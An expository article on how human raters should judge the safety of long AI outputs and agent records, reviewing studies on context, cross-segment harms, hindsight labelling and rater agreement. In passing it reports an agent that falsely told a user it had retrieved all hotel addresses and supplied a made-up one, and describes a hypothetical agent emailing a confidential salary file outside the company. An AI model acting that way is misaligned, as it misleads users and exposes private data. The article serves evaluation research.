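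Showing the parent's question adds a few dozen words to the screen and changes how a rater sees segment 4. A rater who knows the patient is a child might wonder why the answer gives an adult dose. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) found that showing raters only the user's first message produced ratings about as consistent as showing the full dialogue, with much less effort. But those raters were judging whether a system's replies were relevant and useful, and a safety error can depend on details that the first message doesn't contain. Here, a rater who saw only the question and segment 4 still wouldn't know what "the same amount" is.

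Raters are most likely to catch an error that depends on two segments if they read the whole output first, but even raters who know how the segments connect may still disagree about which to flag. The instructions should specify whether to mark the dangerous conclusion, everything that contributes to it, or both with separate labels.

### Choosing a display

A sensible default is to give one rater the user's request and the whole output, and have that person rate the segments in order. If a mistake could do serious harm and involve passages that are far apart, as with doses or legal deadlines, the rater should read the whole output before rating any of it. The rater needs only the segment and the text before it when nothing later could change the rating, for instance if the question is whether an agent had permission for a step when it took it. A segment can be rated alone when its own wording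 settles the question, such as whether it contains a phone number, but judging whether publishing that number is harmful requires context.

A 150-step agent record may be too long for a rater to read in full. The rater can instead see the user's instructions and the steps just before the current one, and search the rest. Records of these searches can also show when the default view is too small. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), the software recorded every time a rater opened the surrounding context. If raters keep opening it for one type of segment, the default view for that type should show more.

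The ratings can also suggest that raters saw too little context. If flags correlate closely with alarming words, as they did for isolated tweets, raters may be judging vocabulary. Generous scores can be another sign, since Siro and colleagues found that ratings became more positive as context shrank. Raters may lack context even when they agree closely with each other.

The most direct way to check whether raters see enough of the output is to have new raters judge a sample of segments with more of it visible and count how many verdicts change. Some would change anyway because people rate differently, so another group should rate the same sample with the original display. If clearly more verdicts change with the wider display, the original was too narrow.

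## Harms that no single segment shows

A rater who has read the whole fever answer can flag segment 9 for its instruction to give a child the adult dose. Other harms don't belong to any one segment, so a rater who spots one may not know where to record it.

### Five kinds of dependence

Two segments that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose segment 3 gives the right dose of paracetamol for a child, and segment 10 gives the right dose of a night-time cold syrup that also contains paracetamol. A parent who follows both gives the child too much. Harm can also build up over more than two segments. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI dialogue, warns that a response may remain polite and reasonable at each point while drifting toward encouraging self-harm or giving unsafe medical guidance.

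A later segment can correct a bad one. If segment 4 tells a parent to give a child an adult dose and segment 11 retracts it, a rater who sees only segment 4 will flag it, but one who has read the whole answer may not. The right rating depends on how people use the answer, since a worried parent may stop reading at the first dose. With agents, a correction often comes too late, because admitting a mistake doesn't restore a deleted folder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter that scores a response while a model is writing it, cuts the response off after confirming harm, which may happen before the correction appears.

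A warning in one segment can change how the next one reads. Segment 6 might end with "Some parents try the remedies below, and all of them are dangerous", and segment 7 might then list the remedies. Read alone, segment 7 looks like terrible advice. But some warnings don't help. "This is for information only" doesn't make a wrong dose safe, and *HaloGuard 2.0* still checks for harm after a disclaimer or a refusal. A rater therefore has to see the warning to judge whether it changes the safety of what follows.

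Distant parts of an output can contradict each other. If the advice is to call a doctor after three days of fever in segment 2 but after a week in segment 11, a parent can't tell which to follow. Agent records contain contradictions too. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent records with safety failures that no attacker caused, gives the example of an agent looking up hotel addresses. One lookup times out, but the agent tells the user that it has retrieved all the addresses and supplies one it made up. The message looks fine to a rater who hasn't seen the failed lookup.

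The harm from an agent's step may appear only much later. For example, an agent might read a confidential salary file at step 12 and email it to someone outside the company at step 130.

### Should a rater flag the early step?

Reading the salary file may have been part of the agent's job. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, mark three points in an unsafe record. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step is the last one at which intervening still prevents the harm. If the agent addresses a draft to the outsider at step 129 and sends the file at step 130, the signal is step 129, and step 130 is both the boundary and the last preventable step. Step 12 is none of these, unless something in the record already suggested that the agent would misuse the file. In an example from the paper, a monitor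 that flagged personal data in the first two steps would have blocked a report that the agent had permission to write.

To train their monitor, Gu and colleagues added 512 unsafe records, each paired with a harmless record that was identical up to the boundary and then differed in one detail, such as the recipient or a permission. A language model wrote and checked the pairs, so they don't measure human raters' accuracy. But they do show that no rater can tell from the shared steps which record will become unsafe, so a rater who marks one of those steps unsafe in one record and safe in the other is using hindsight.

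Teams disagree about whether annotators should judge actions with hindsight. In *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, annotators see the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but nothing that happens afterwards. *DreamGuard* (2026) has human reviewers use later consequences to find the first hazardous step, but doesn't let them choose a step just because it looks sensitive. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels only complete records, because the safety of an action may depend on earlier file access or later network activity.

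*Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels only the steps that carry out an attack as harmful, because labelling every step harmful would obscure when to intervene. It cautions that the other steps aren't risk-free, so calling the preparation harmless would understate the risk. *JANUS* (2026) adds a third label, "potential unsafe", for partial records that contain some risk but no explicit harmful intent. GPT-5.5 gave this label to 22,415 of 75,180 partial records, or about 30%. If human raters found uncertain cases that often, having to choose between safe and unsafe would force them to guess on a large share of the records.

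Whether raters should use hindsight depends on what the ratings are for. A monitor that has to stop an agent during a task will never have hindsight, so its training labels shouldn't rely on it. Someone grading a finished record can use hindsight, but should mark "contributed to the leak at step 130" separately from "unsafe when taken". Otherwise, a model trained on the ratings may learn that opening a salary file is always wrong.

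### Translations mixed from several systems

Showing raters the full text while they score each segment is supposed to let them see connections between segments and still identify where the fault lies. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether segment scores change when the segments don't fit together.

The researchers used 23 English documents (news, social media and fiction), divided into 307 segments, each a sentence or a paragraph. Nine translation systems and one human had translated them into Korean, giving 3,070 translated segments. Professional translators rated each one in three conditions. In the first, the segment appeared alone. In the second, it appeared within a complete document translated by a single system. The third looked the same, but each segment's translation came from a randomly chosen system. With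 two ratings per segment in each condition, the ten translators made 18,420 judgments.

Mixing systems is easy to notice in Korean, because the verb at the end of each sentence shows how formal the speaker is. In one mixed social media post, three consecutive sentences were plain, then formal and polite, then informal and polite. Names and technical terms also changed partway through some passages.

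The translators marked errors, labelled each one major or minor, and scored every segment from 0 to 100. The document score was the average of its segment scores. Nobody told the translators that some documents were mixtures.

| Condition | Mean score | Errors marked per segment | Major errors | Segments with no errors | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 85.56 | 2.36 | 0.63 | 12.8% | 76 |
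| Coherent document | 86.11 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 15.5% | 61 |
| Mixed document | 86.93 | 2.37 | 0.53 | 15.7% | 56 |

The translators do not appear to have penalized the inconsistencies. The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the others, but by less than the 3 points the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The translators also did not mark more errors near the joins between segments. About half of all marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment, in both coherent and mixed documents. The ranking of the conditions on agreement changed depending on whether agreement was calculated by segment or by document.

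People who looked for the inconsistencies could notice them. In a separate check, three researchers compared 102 pairs of passages. Each pair had a coherent version and a mixed version of the same six segments. When asked which version read like the work of a single consistent translator, the researchers picked the coherent one in 87.3% of trials.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with "the protocol, not the annotator". In their view, the translators could perceive the problem, but the form had nowhere to record it. They add that seeing the document did change how the translators worked. Scores for isolated segments accounted for 52% of the variation in mixed-document scores but only 20% in coherent-document scores. They attribute this difference to the translators going back to judging each segment separately when a document wasn't coherent.

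The instructions told translators to mark the text and lower the segment's score if its terminology, formality or logic clashed with another segment, and gave a Korean example of each. The form therefore had a place for these errors, but it was awkward to use. If sentence 5 is plain and sentence 6 is formal, it is unclear which one contains the mistake.

The translators may also have noticed the clashes and considered them minor. *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) had already found that not all context influences human judgment. Or the translators may have missed the clashes. The 87.3% comes from different people, who had both versions in front of them and knew from the question what to look for. The researchers didn't add a question about coherence to the form because they wanted to test the method as people use it, so we don't know whether a better form would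 have changed the result.

The experiment still suggests that showing raters the whole document may not be enough. Its translators saw whole documents but scored segments, and the scores barely changed. When Läubli and colleagues asked translators for one verdict on a whole article, the translators' preferences did shift. The studies differ in other ways, but what raters are asked to judge probably matters as well as how much text they see.

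### From translation to safety

The result probably doesn't carry over to the adult dose example. The mixed documents had inconsistent style, names and terms, but they still contained translations of the right content in the right order. A rater can reasonably overlook a change in politeness, but one who realizes that a child will get an adult dose has a strong reason to say so, and segment 9 is an obvious place to do it.

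The paracetamol example is much closer to the translation problem. Segments 3 and 10 are both correct, so a form that only lets raters mark each of the 12 segments safe or unsafe gives them no accurate way to report the danger. They can either flag a segment that contains no error or mark both safe. Two raters who see the same danger might choose differently, and their disagreement would look like carelessness.

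This experiment's results may not generalize even within translation. It covered one language pair and one rating method, and two works of fiction supplied about 45% of the judgments. Mixing documents also can't produce some errors that a single system makes across sentences, such as choosing the wrong person for a pronoun.

A version for safety would not be hard to run. Researchers could take safe answers and change one detail in each so that every segment still passes when read alone but the complete answer is dangerous. Raters would score the segments of both versions with the full text visible, and half of them would also answer a question about the whole. If only that half caught the danger, the problem would be that the rating form lacks such a question. If neither half did, raters would need more help connecting the segments.

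### Judging arguments in pieces

Some researchers have shown each rater only a small piece of the material to test whether many raters together can still reach a sound verdict. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tried this with claims about film reviews. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the goal was to learn whether certain approaches to AI alignment are viable, including debate, in which a person judges competing arguments.

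An expert read a complete review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Other participants judged one step of the argument at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps. They were told either to assume the smaller claims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was, or to estimate how likely a smaller claim was from its quotations.

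At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, which is the same rule as rating an output unsafe if any segment is unsafe. The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

Participants who saw only the main claim were right 55% of the time, roughly chance. Accuracy was 65% with quotations and 69% with both quotations and smaller claims. In that last version, the method accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

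Even 69% is probably too high. The researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, separately for each version, and two other settings for the version with smaller claims gave 59% and 55%. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and picked claims that suited the method. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although the researchers tried to exclude anyone who had picked up extra context. The results don't show that adding smaller claims was better than using quotations alone.

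The mistakes are more useful than the accuracy figures. One false claim about a film review was that the film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Other parts of the review showed that the characters were older, including one who had graduated from college, but this evidence was too scattered for the second expert to fit into a short quotation. In another review, a paragraph about a character's miserable day made the film sound good, although no single sentence said much about the film's quality.

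To examine the errors more closely, the researchers used a looser cutoff, which let nine false claims pass. In eight of the nine, participants had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Safety raters could have the same difficulty with a segment that omits a necessary warning, since they can't tell whether the warning appears elsewhere.

Ought's participants also had help from someone who had read the whole review and worked out how the pieces were connected, which raters of a segmented answer lack. For the fever answer, the equivalent would be a separate item saying "Segment 4 gives an adult dose, and segment 9 tells the parent to give the child that amount". Anyone could judge that item, but someone has to read both segments to write it.

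### Four remedies and their costs

The table assumes 12 segments of 200 words, and one rater who already reads them all.

| Remedy | Extra work on the fever answer | Would it catch the dosing error? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the whole answer | 1 more question | Yes, if the rater connects the two segments |
| Ask about links from each segment | 12 more questions | Yes, if the rater finds the link |
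| Show a running summary | 11 summaries to write, check and read | Only if the summary keeps the dose |
| Overlap the segments | 2,000 more words to read, with 400-word segments | No |

Researchers have tested a separate whole-output question on a large scale in translation. In the 2019 and 2020 WMT comparisons, raters scored each document after scoring its segments. Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that raters spent an average of 12 seconds on the document score in 2019 and 6 in 2020. In 2020, the document score correlated at 0.92 with the average of the segment scores, and they suggest that this might justify dropping the document score.

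Dropping the document score would be a mistake in safety grading. Document and segment scores can correlate very highly across thousands of documents even if they disagree on the few where the danger comes from segments in combination, and the document score is there to catch those few. Raters may also have based the document score on the segment scores they had just given. A safety form should therefore include a question that the segment ratings don't cover, such as "Could someone who follows all of this advice come to harm?", and leave space to name the segments involved. This question adds more reading if 12 people rate one segment each, because someone then has to read the entire answer to respond.

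Raters could be asked directly about links between segments, with a question such as "Does anything elsewhere in the answer change how safe this segment is? If so, where?" This would let the rater in the paracetamol example record the problem, and would show its location better than a single verdict on the whole answer. Asking about every pair separately would be impractical, since 12 segments make 66 pairs and a 150-step agent record makes 11,175.

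The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The 87.3% in Kim and colleagues' check shows that people can find inconsistency when asked to look for it, but they had a coherent version for comparison, which safety raters won't have. Raters may also start answering "no" automatically after several segments with no links, so a team should include some AI answers with known links to see whether raters catch them.

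Siro and colleagues tested summaries with human raters on 40 conversations about film recommendations. When raters judged whether a reply was relevant, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.53 with no earlier conversation, 0.60 with a GPT-4 summary of it and 0.70 with the full earlier conversation. For usefulness, the summary made almost no difference (0.63, against 0.64 without it). Agreement was higher with the user's first message alone than with the summary, at 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. With so few conversations, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

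The summaries needed checking too. The team regenerated 15 that left out more than a third of the films mentioned, and raters complained that summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. A safety summary is harder to write because a detail may not look important until later. "Gives dosing advice for a common fever medicine" accurately summarizes segment 4 but leaves out the detail a rater needs at segment 9.

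For agents, a note on what each step changed may be safer than a summary that someone keeps rewriting. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) gives an automated judge such notes for every step and has it decide whether the whole record contains a safety risk. A person could work from the same notes, but 150 of them is a lot to read, and a note as brief as "opened a file" would hide the problem in the salary example.

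Overlapping segments are the weakest of the four remedies. In the nearest test of them, Kim and colleagues tried SLIDE, an automatic translation metric that scores a few consecutive segments at a time. Its average scores for coherent and mixed documents differed by only 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters might do better, but they can only connect statements that appear in the same segment.

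With 400-word segments that start every 200 words, any two statements up to 200 words apart will appear together in at least one segment. This keeps the home-care advice with the exception for young babies, but segments 4 and 9 are too far apart to be joined this way. To guarantee that statements 1,000 words apart appear together, segments would have to be 1,200 words long. Covering the fever answer would take seven of them, or 8,400 words, and a rater could read the whole answer three times in the time needed to read them all.

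## Does splitting make raters agree more?

Proponents of splitting first hoped that raters would agree more about short pieces of text than about a long output. Researchers have tested this on summaries, translations and medical advice. Segment ratings usually did agree more, but some of that increase is an arithmetic effect that would appear even if splitting didn't improve anyone's judgment.

### Clauses against whole summaries

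In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) made the first comparison between rating whole summaries and rating smaller units. They began by surveying 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, and found that only 44 had people evaluate summaries that long. Of those 44, 37 collected ratings of the whole summary and six used smaller units. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the raters agreed, so most teams had chosen a method without evidence that it was the better one.

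The researchers then had people use both methods to rate 120 summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether the original text supports what the summary states. Some covered science fiction stories and averaged 227 words, while the others covered biomedical papers and averaged 205 words. Models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. Because the models tended to copy from the biomedical papers, the researchers stopped them from copying long phrases in half of their biomedical summaries.

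Three raters scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the medical papers. For the segment ratings, three raters judged whether the source supported each clause. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that the rater judged to be supported. The researchers chose clauses because the sentences contained too much information for a single judgment.

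To measure disagreement, they took the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. On a 100-point scale, the results were:

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Averaged clause verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

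The clause method had the smaller spread every time, and both methods put the summarization systems in the same order.

Rating every clause takes a lot of work, so the team also tested whether rating half of them would be enough. They drew a different random half of the clauses for each rater from the existing ratings. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full ratings did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The spread between raters grew by 30 to 40%. When raters covered 30% of the clauses or fewer, the medical summaries had a wider spread than with whole-summary ratings.

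Rating only a sample of segments is much riskier in safety grading. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though the summaries they tested had many. The fever answer has one dangerous instruction, in segment 9 of 12. A rater who checks six segments at random has a 50% chance of not rating it, and three raters who draw their segments independently have a one in eight chance of all skipping it.

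The two methods also used different raters. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project, whose raters had helped to create the dataset. The clause verdicts came from six freelancers who had passed a test of spotting planted errors. For the medical papers, the researchers worried that people who had rated clauses would be biased, so they hired three others, two with PhDs in biomedical fields, to rate whole summaries. The clause raters also saw likely supporting passages highlighted in the source. A separate test suggests this made little difference, since raters judged 93% of clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them.

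Accuracy and agreement can vary greatly between groups of raters. When recruiting, the researchers had candidates judge clauses from story summaries, some with planted errors. Crowd workers were right 62% of the time and agreed with a kappa of only 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Both groups judged clauses, so short segments did not make up for unsuitable raters.

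The rating scale also affects the measured spread. Suppose the five-point scale converts to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If two raters choose the same point and the third chooses the next one up, the standard deviation is 11.8, the same as the average spread for the medical papers. Raters who were only one step apart could therefore have produced most of that spread.

### What averaging does to the spread

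The clause method also has an advantage that doesn't depend on better judgment. Each score is an average of many verdicts, so it varies less than the individual verdicts do.

Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and a rater has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. A single verdict, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. For the average of 25 verdicts,

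$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{25}} = \frac{0.3}{5} = 0.06$$

or 6 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the 6.8 and 7.3 in the table, yet the rater still gets one clause in ten wrong.

The 10% error rate is invented but plausible. Three raters with that error rate would all give the same verdict on 73% of clauses. Krishna and colleagues report that all three of their raters agreed on 74% of the medical clauses (Fleiss' kappa 0.53) and 82% of the story clauses (kappa 0.74). So raters could disagree about a quarter of the medical clauses and still end up with summary scores only about 7 points apart.

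The half-sample result fits this explanation. Averaging half as many independent verdicts should raise the standard deviation by 41%, and the researchers saw a rise of 30 to 40%. The test is imperfect because the raters were then judging different clauses, which adds some spread.

A steadier average is still useful for comparing which of two systems makes fewer unsupported claims. But a safety team usually wants to know whether an answer contains a dangerous passage, and where. If one rater flags only segment 9 of the fever answer and another flags only a harmless segment about fluids, both score the answer 11 out of 12. The spread between their scores is zero, even though they disagree about where the problem is.

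In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), agreement rose when the researchers measured it over larger units, using the same labels. Experts and crowd workers labelled single comments according to whether they inappropriately targeted someone. The researchers then recalculated agreement for whole branches of the discussion. Kappa between crowd workers rose from 0.36 for comments to 0.54 for branches, and between experts from 0.58 to 0.63. Raters often disagreed about which comment was the problem but agreed that the discussion contained one.

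### Translation scores

The translation comparisons at WMT avoid some of the problems with the summary study, since the same people scored segments and whole documents on the same 0 to 100 scale. Grundkiewicz and colleagues counted two raters as agreeing if their scores were no more than 15 points apart, then calculated kappa:

| Year and display | Document score | Average of segment scores |
|---|---|---|
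| 2019, one segment per screen | 0.280 | 0.433 |
| 2020, whole document visible | 0.333 | 0.390 |

These kappas imply that two raters came within 15 points of each other on about 49% of document scores and 60% of segment averages in 2019, and on about 52% and 56% in 2020.

Raters agreed more on segment averages than on document scores in both years, but the gap was much smaller when they could see the whole document, which also made them take 68% longer. The gap shrank because agreement on document scores rose while agreement on segment averages fell. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that agreement on segment averages was higher in 2019 because raters had less context and may all have been giving translations the benefit of the doubt. But the articles and systems also differed between the two years, so this explanation remains a guess.

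The kappa calculation probably also favors the averages. It assumes that a rater choosing at random would be equally likely to give any score from 1 to 100. Real scores cluster, and averages cluster more tightly because high and low segment scores cancel out. Two averages are therefore more likely to fall within 15 points of each other by chance than the formula assumes.

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from the scores that raters gave. For the four languages compared in both years, alpha in 2019 was 0.465 for segment averages and 0.340 for document scores. In 2020 it was 0.297 and 0.282. The advantage of segment ratings had almost disappeared in 2020, when raters had the whole document in view, as safety raters normally should.

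Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, did not average the sentence scores at all, so her results are free of this problem. Professional translators judged English news that software had translated into Brazilian Portuguese. There were two sets of articles, matched for length and difficulty, each with 32 documents and 500 sentences. One pair of translators rated the first set as single sentences in random order and the second set as whole documents, with one score for each. Another pair did the reverse. Cohen's kappa within each pair was:

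| Judgment | First pair, sentences | First pair, documents | Second pair, sentences | Second pair, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Type of error | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Better of two translations | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Raters agreed more on sentences than on full documents in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was fluency in the second pair, and Castilho suggests that fluency may be easier to judge in a full text. For adequacy, she suspects that translators struggled to choose one score for a document that mixed good and bad sentences. More than 60% of the documents got the second-highest of four grades.

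The study was small, and each document figure rests on only 32 documents. One translator in the first pair was distracted, so Castilho added a fifth translator to check the results. Among the first pair and the fifth translator, kappa for adequacy was 0.04 for sentences and −0.12 for documents. Agreement was again higher for sentences, but barely better than chance.

Translators disagreed about single sentences for a different reason, often missing context. In a sentence about football, the software had mistranslated "fired" and "box". One translator recognized the sport and decided that none of the meaning had survived, while two others thought all of it had. One of those two couldn't tell whether "Hazard" was a player's name or an ordinary noun.

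Changing the unit can even reverse the ranking of documents by rater agreement. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with mixed translations, coherent documents had the highest agreement per document and the lowest per segment.

### Rare harms and kappa

Translation errors are common. One pair of translators in Castilho's study agreed that all 32 documents contained at least one error. But unsafe segments are usually rare, which strongly affects kappa.

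Suppose two raters judge 1,000 segments and each flags 50 of them, or 5%. They both flag the same 20 segments, and each flags 30 that the other passes. Neither flags the remaining 920, so they agree on 940 segments, or 94%. By chance they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.37$$

Now suppose that half the segments look unsafe. Each rater flags 500, they share 470 of those flags, and again they agree on 94% of the segments. Chance agreement is now only 50%:

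$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.88$$

If the purpose of the ratings is to find unsafe segments, the pair of raters is less reliable when harm is rare, despite the 94% agreement. In that case, each rater flags 50 segments, and the other rater flags only 20 of those, or 40%. When harm is common, the other rater flags 94% of the segments that each rater flags.

The same problem appears in *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark for which annotators labelled 1,440 responses. They agreed on whether a response was safe 85.83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.714. They agreed on which variety of Arabic it used 98.12% of the time, but kappa was only 0.419 because the large majority of responses were in the standard variety.

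In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), the four annotators agreed fairly well on whether a Punjabi song was toxic (Fleiss' kappa 0.65) and very well on profanity (0.84). Kappa for casteism was −0.0016, but very few songs had been labelled casteist, so a handful of decisions determined the score. We can't infer from that result whether the annotators would agree on casteism if they saw more examples.

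Splitting outputs into segments makes a smaller share of the rated items unsafe, which can lower kappa even if raters are just as accurate. For example, if half of 100 answers are unsafe, and each unsafe answer has one unsafe segment out of 12, the base rate is 50% for answers and about 4% for segments. If two raters judge independently and each is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe items, their kappa would be 0.81 for answers and 0.41 for segments.

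Averaging therefore makes splitting look better than it is, and kappa on individual segments can make it look worse. Comparing the methods on the final safety grade avoids both problems, since every output gets one under either method. Teams should also report how many unsafe segments each rater flagged and how many of those flags the raters shared, because "40% of flags confirmed" is easier to act on than a kappa of 0.37.

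### The nearest thing to a direct trial

A search found no trial that compared segment-by-segment rating with whole-output rating on the safety of long AI outputs. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports related evidence from short texts, which students labelled as toxic or not and marked for toxic words. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the labels and 0.55 for the marks, so narrowing the question to the exact words didn't raise agreement. But the students marked words only after labelling the text, and a mark could cover the whole sentence, so the study didn't compare two ways of reaching a verdict.

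Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *LONGQAEVAL*. They collected three answers to each of 100 medical questions from real patients, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. Each rater used both methods, in an order varied so that neither always came first. In one method, they rated the whole answer. In the other, they rated up to six sentences in turn, each highlighted within the whole answer.

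The researchers compared the raters sentence by sentence on a three-point scale. They also combined each rater's sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. For the other two questions, it passed if it had at least one good sentence.

| Question | Whole answer | Sentences (two scorings) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
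| Is it relevant to the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

These figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread the ratings evenly over the available categories.

Splitting raised agreement on correctness and sharply lowered it on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but relevance builds up over several sentences. Raters of language-model answers likewise tend to agree more on specific errors than on which answer they prefer overall.

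The question about risks is the closest to safety, and its result is inconclusive because the size of the gain depends on the scoring. The researchers point out that raters had to think about what an answer should have included but didn't. Highlighting a sentence helps little with that. They also warn that sentence ratings may miss errors that span sentences, for example in dosages.

Rare errors might explain the large gain in agreement on correctness. Averaging can't explain it, since neither scoring method compares averages. For a yes-or-no verdict, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 means that two raters agree 94% of the time, the same percentage as in both examples above. With the sentence method, correctness scores averaged 0.98 for GPT-4's answers, 0.93 for Llama's and 0.99 for the physicians'. If those averages mean that about 97% of verdicts were "correct", two raters who chose "correct"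 at random 97% of the time would also agree about 94% of the time, so the physician raters may have agreed mostly because there were so few errors to find.

Rating each sentence also raised the correctness scores of physicians' answers, from 0.78 with whole-answer ratings to 0.99. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and the researchers suspect that raters had mistaken brevity for inaccuracy. If so, splitting corrected a bias largely separate from rater agreement. Such a bias could matter in safety grading, because a long, thorough answer may seem more trustworthy than it is.

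Raters spent an average of 460 seconds on each answer with the sentence method and 239 seconds with the whole-answer method. They found sentence ratings harder but less frustrating, and they were about equally confident in both. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and agreement stayed about the same. This shortcut has the same weakness as rating half the clauses.

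The answers averaged between 106 and 170 tokens, and a token is usually a little shorter than a word. The fever answer is about 20 times as long. Nobody had planted errors in the medical answers, so the trial measured whether the physicians agreed but not whether they caught mistakes.

### Disagreement about what counts as unsafe

So far, the disagreements have mostly come from raters who missed something, lacked context or weighed faults differently. Raters can also read the same passage carefully, understand it fully and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

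*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how common disagreement can be. It contains 350 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The 123 raters, recruited in the United States and balanced by age and by race or ethnicity, each judged every conversation. Removing 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, left 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of all the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

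The raters could see the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply, so they were already rating a short segment with full context. They still disagreed, even though each rating covered up to 16 specific questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems.

Experts at the company also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In most of those cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts write the rating guidelines, so part of this gap may come from their knowing the rules better.

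Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) reanalyzed the ratings in *Annotation alignment*, this time keeping 112 raters. They split the raters at random into two halves and compared the share in each half who called a conversation unsafe. The two shares correlated at 0.95 across the conversations, so if 40% of a large group call a reply unsafe, a similar group will probably divide in much the same way. Individual raters still disagreed, and a typical rater's correlation with the overall average was only 0.51.

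Disagreement about whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all would directly affect ratings of the fever answer. Movva and colleagues looked at 27 conversations that GPT-4 had rated safe and most people had rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice, and the chatbot had given a harmless reply. The raters seem to have been less willing than GPT-4 to accept any such advice from a chatbot.

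A rater with that view might flag almost every segment of the fever answer, while another flags only segment 9. Splitting the answer into smaller segments wouldn't make them agree more, because averaging reduces only independent errors, and a strict standard affects every segment in the same direction. If one rater flags 20% of segments and another flags 40% because of a stricter standard, their scores stay 20 points apart whether the answer has 12 segments or 120.

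Raters' backgrounds explain some of these differences. Aroyo and colleagues found that some racial groups agreed among themselves more than others did, although which group agreed most depended on the measure. But Movva and colleagues found that raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in how closely they matched GPT-4 as the full set of raters did. Choosing raters from one group wouldn't remove the disagreement, and it would hide everyone else's views.

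Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, analyzed 5,372 comments from people who had rated AI-generated images for harm. Many raised moral or emotional objections that didn't fit the official categories. Some raters also counted poor image quality, or a mismatch between the image and the request, as part of the harm. One rater wrote that red paint was "Scary without knowing it is paint". People who rate text may weigh similar considerations without having anywhere to record them.

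Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items. Segment ratings could help if raters also give a reason for each flag. A pharmacist can check a reason like "This is an adult dose", while "A chatbot shouldn't give this advice" raises a question of policy. The developer can settle that question in the instructions, though some raters will still think the policy is wrong.

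### What a fair trial would look like

Any fair trial has to give both methods the same amount of raters' time. Bologna and colleagues' physicians took nearly twice as long to rate sentences, so a team could have bought almost two whole-answer ratings for the price of one set of sentence ratings. Averaging two independent ratings divides their standard deviation by √2. If the same ratio of times applied to Krishna and colleagues' summaries, pairs of whole-summary ratings would have had these spreads:

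| Summaries | Two whole-summary ratings, averaged | One set of clause verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, copying blocked | 8.3 | 9.3 |

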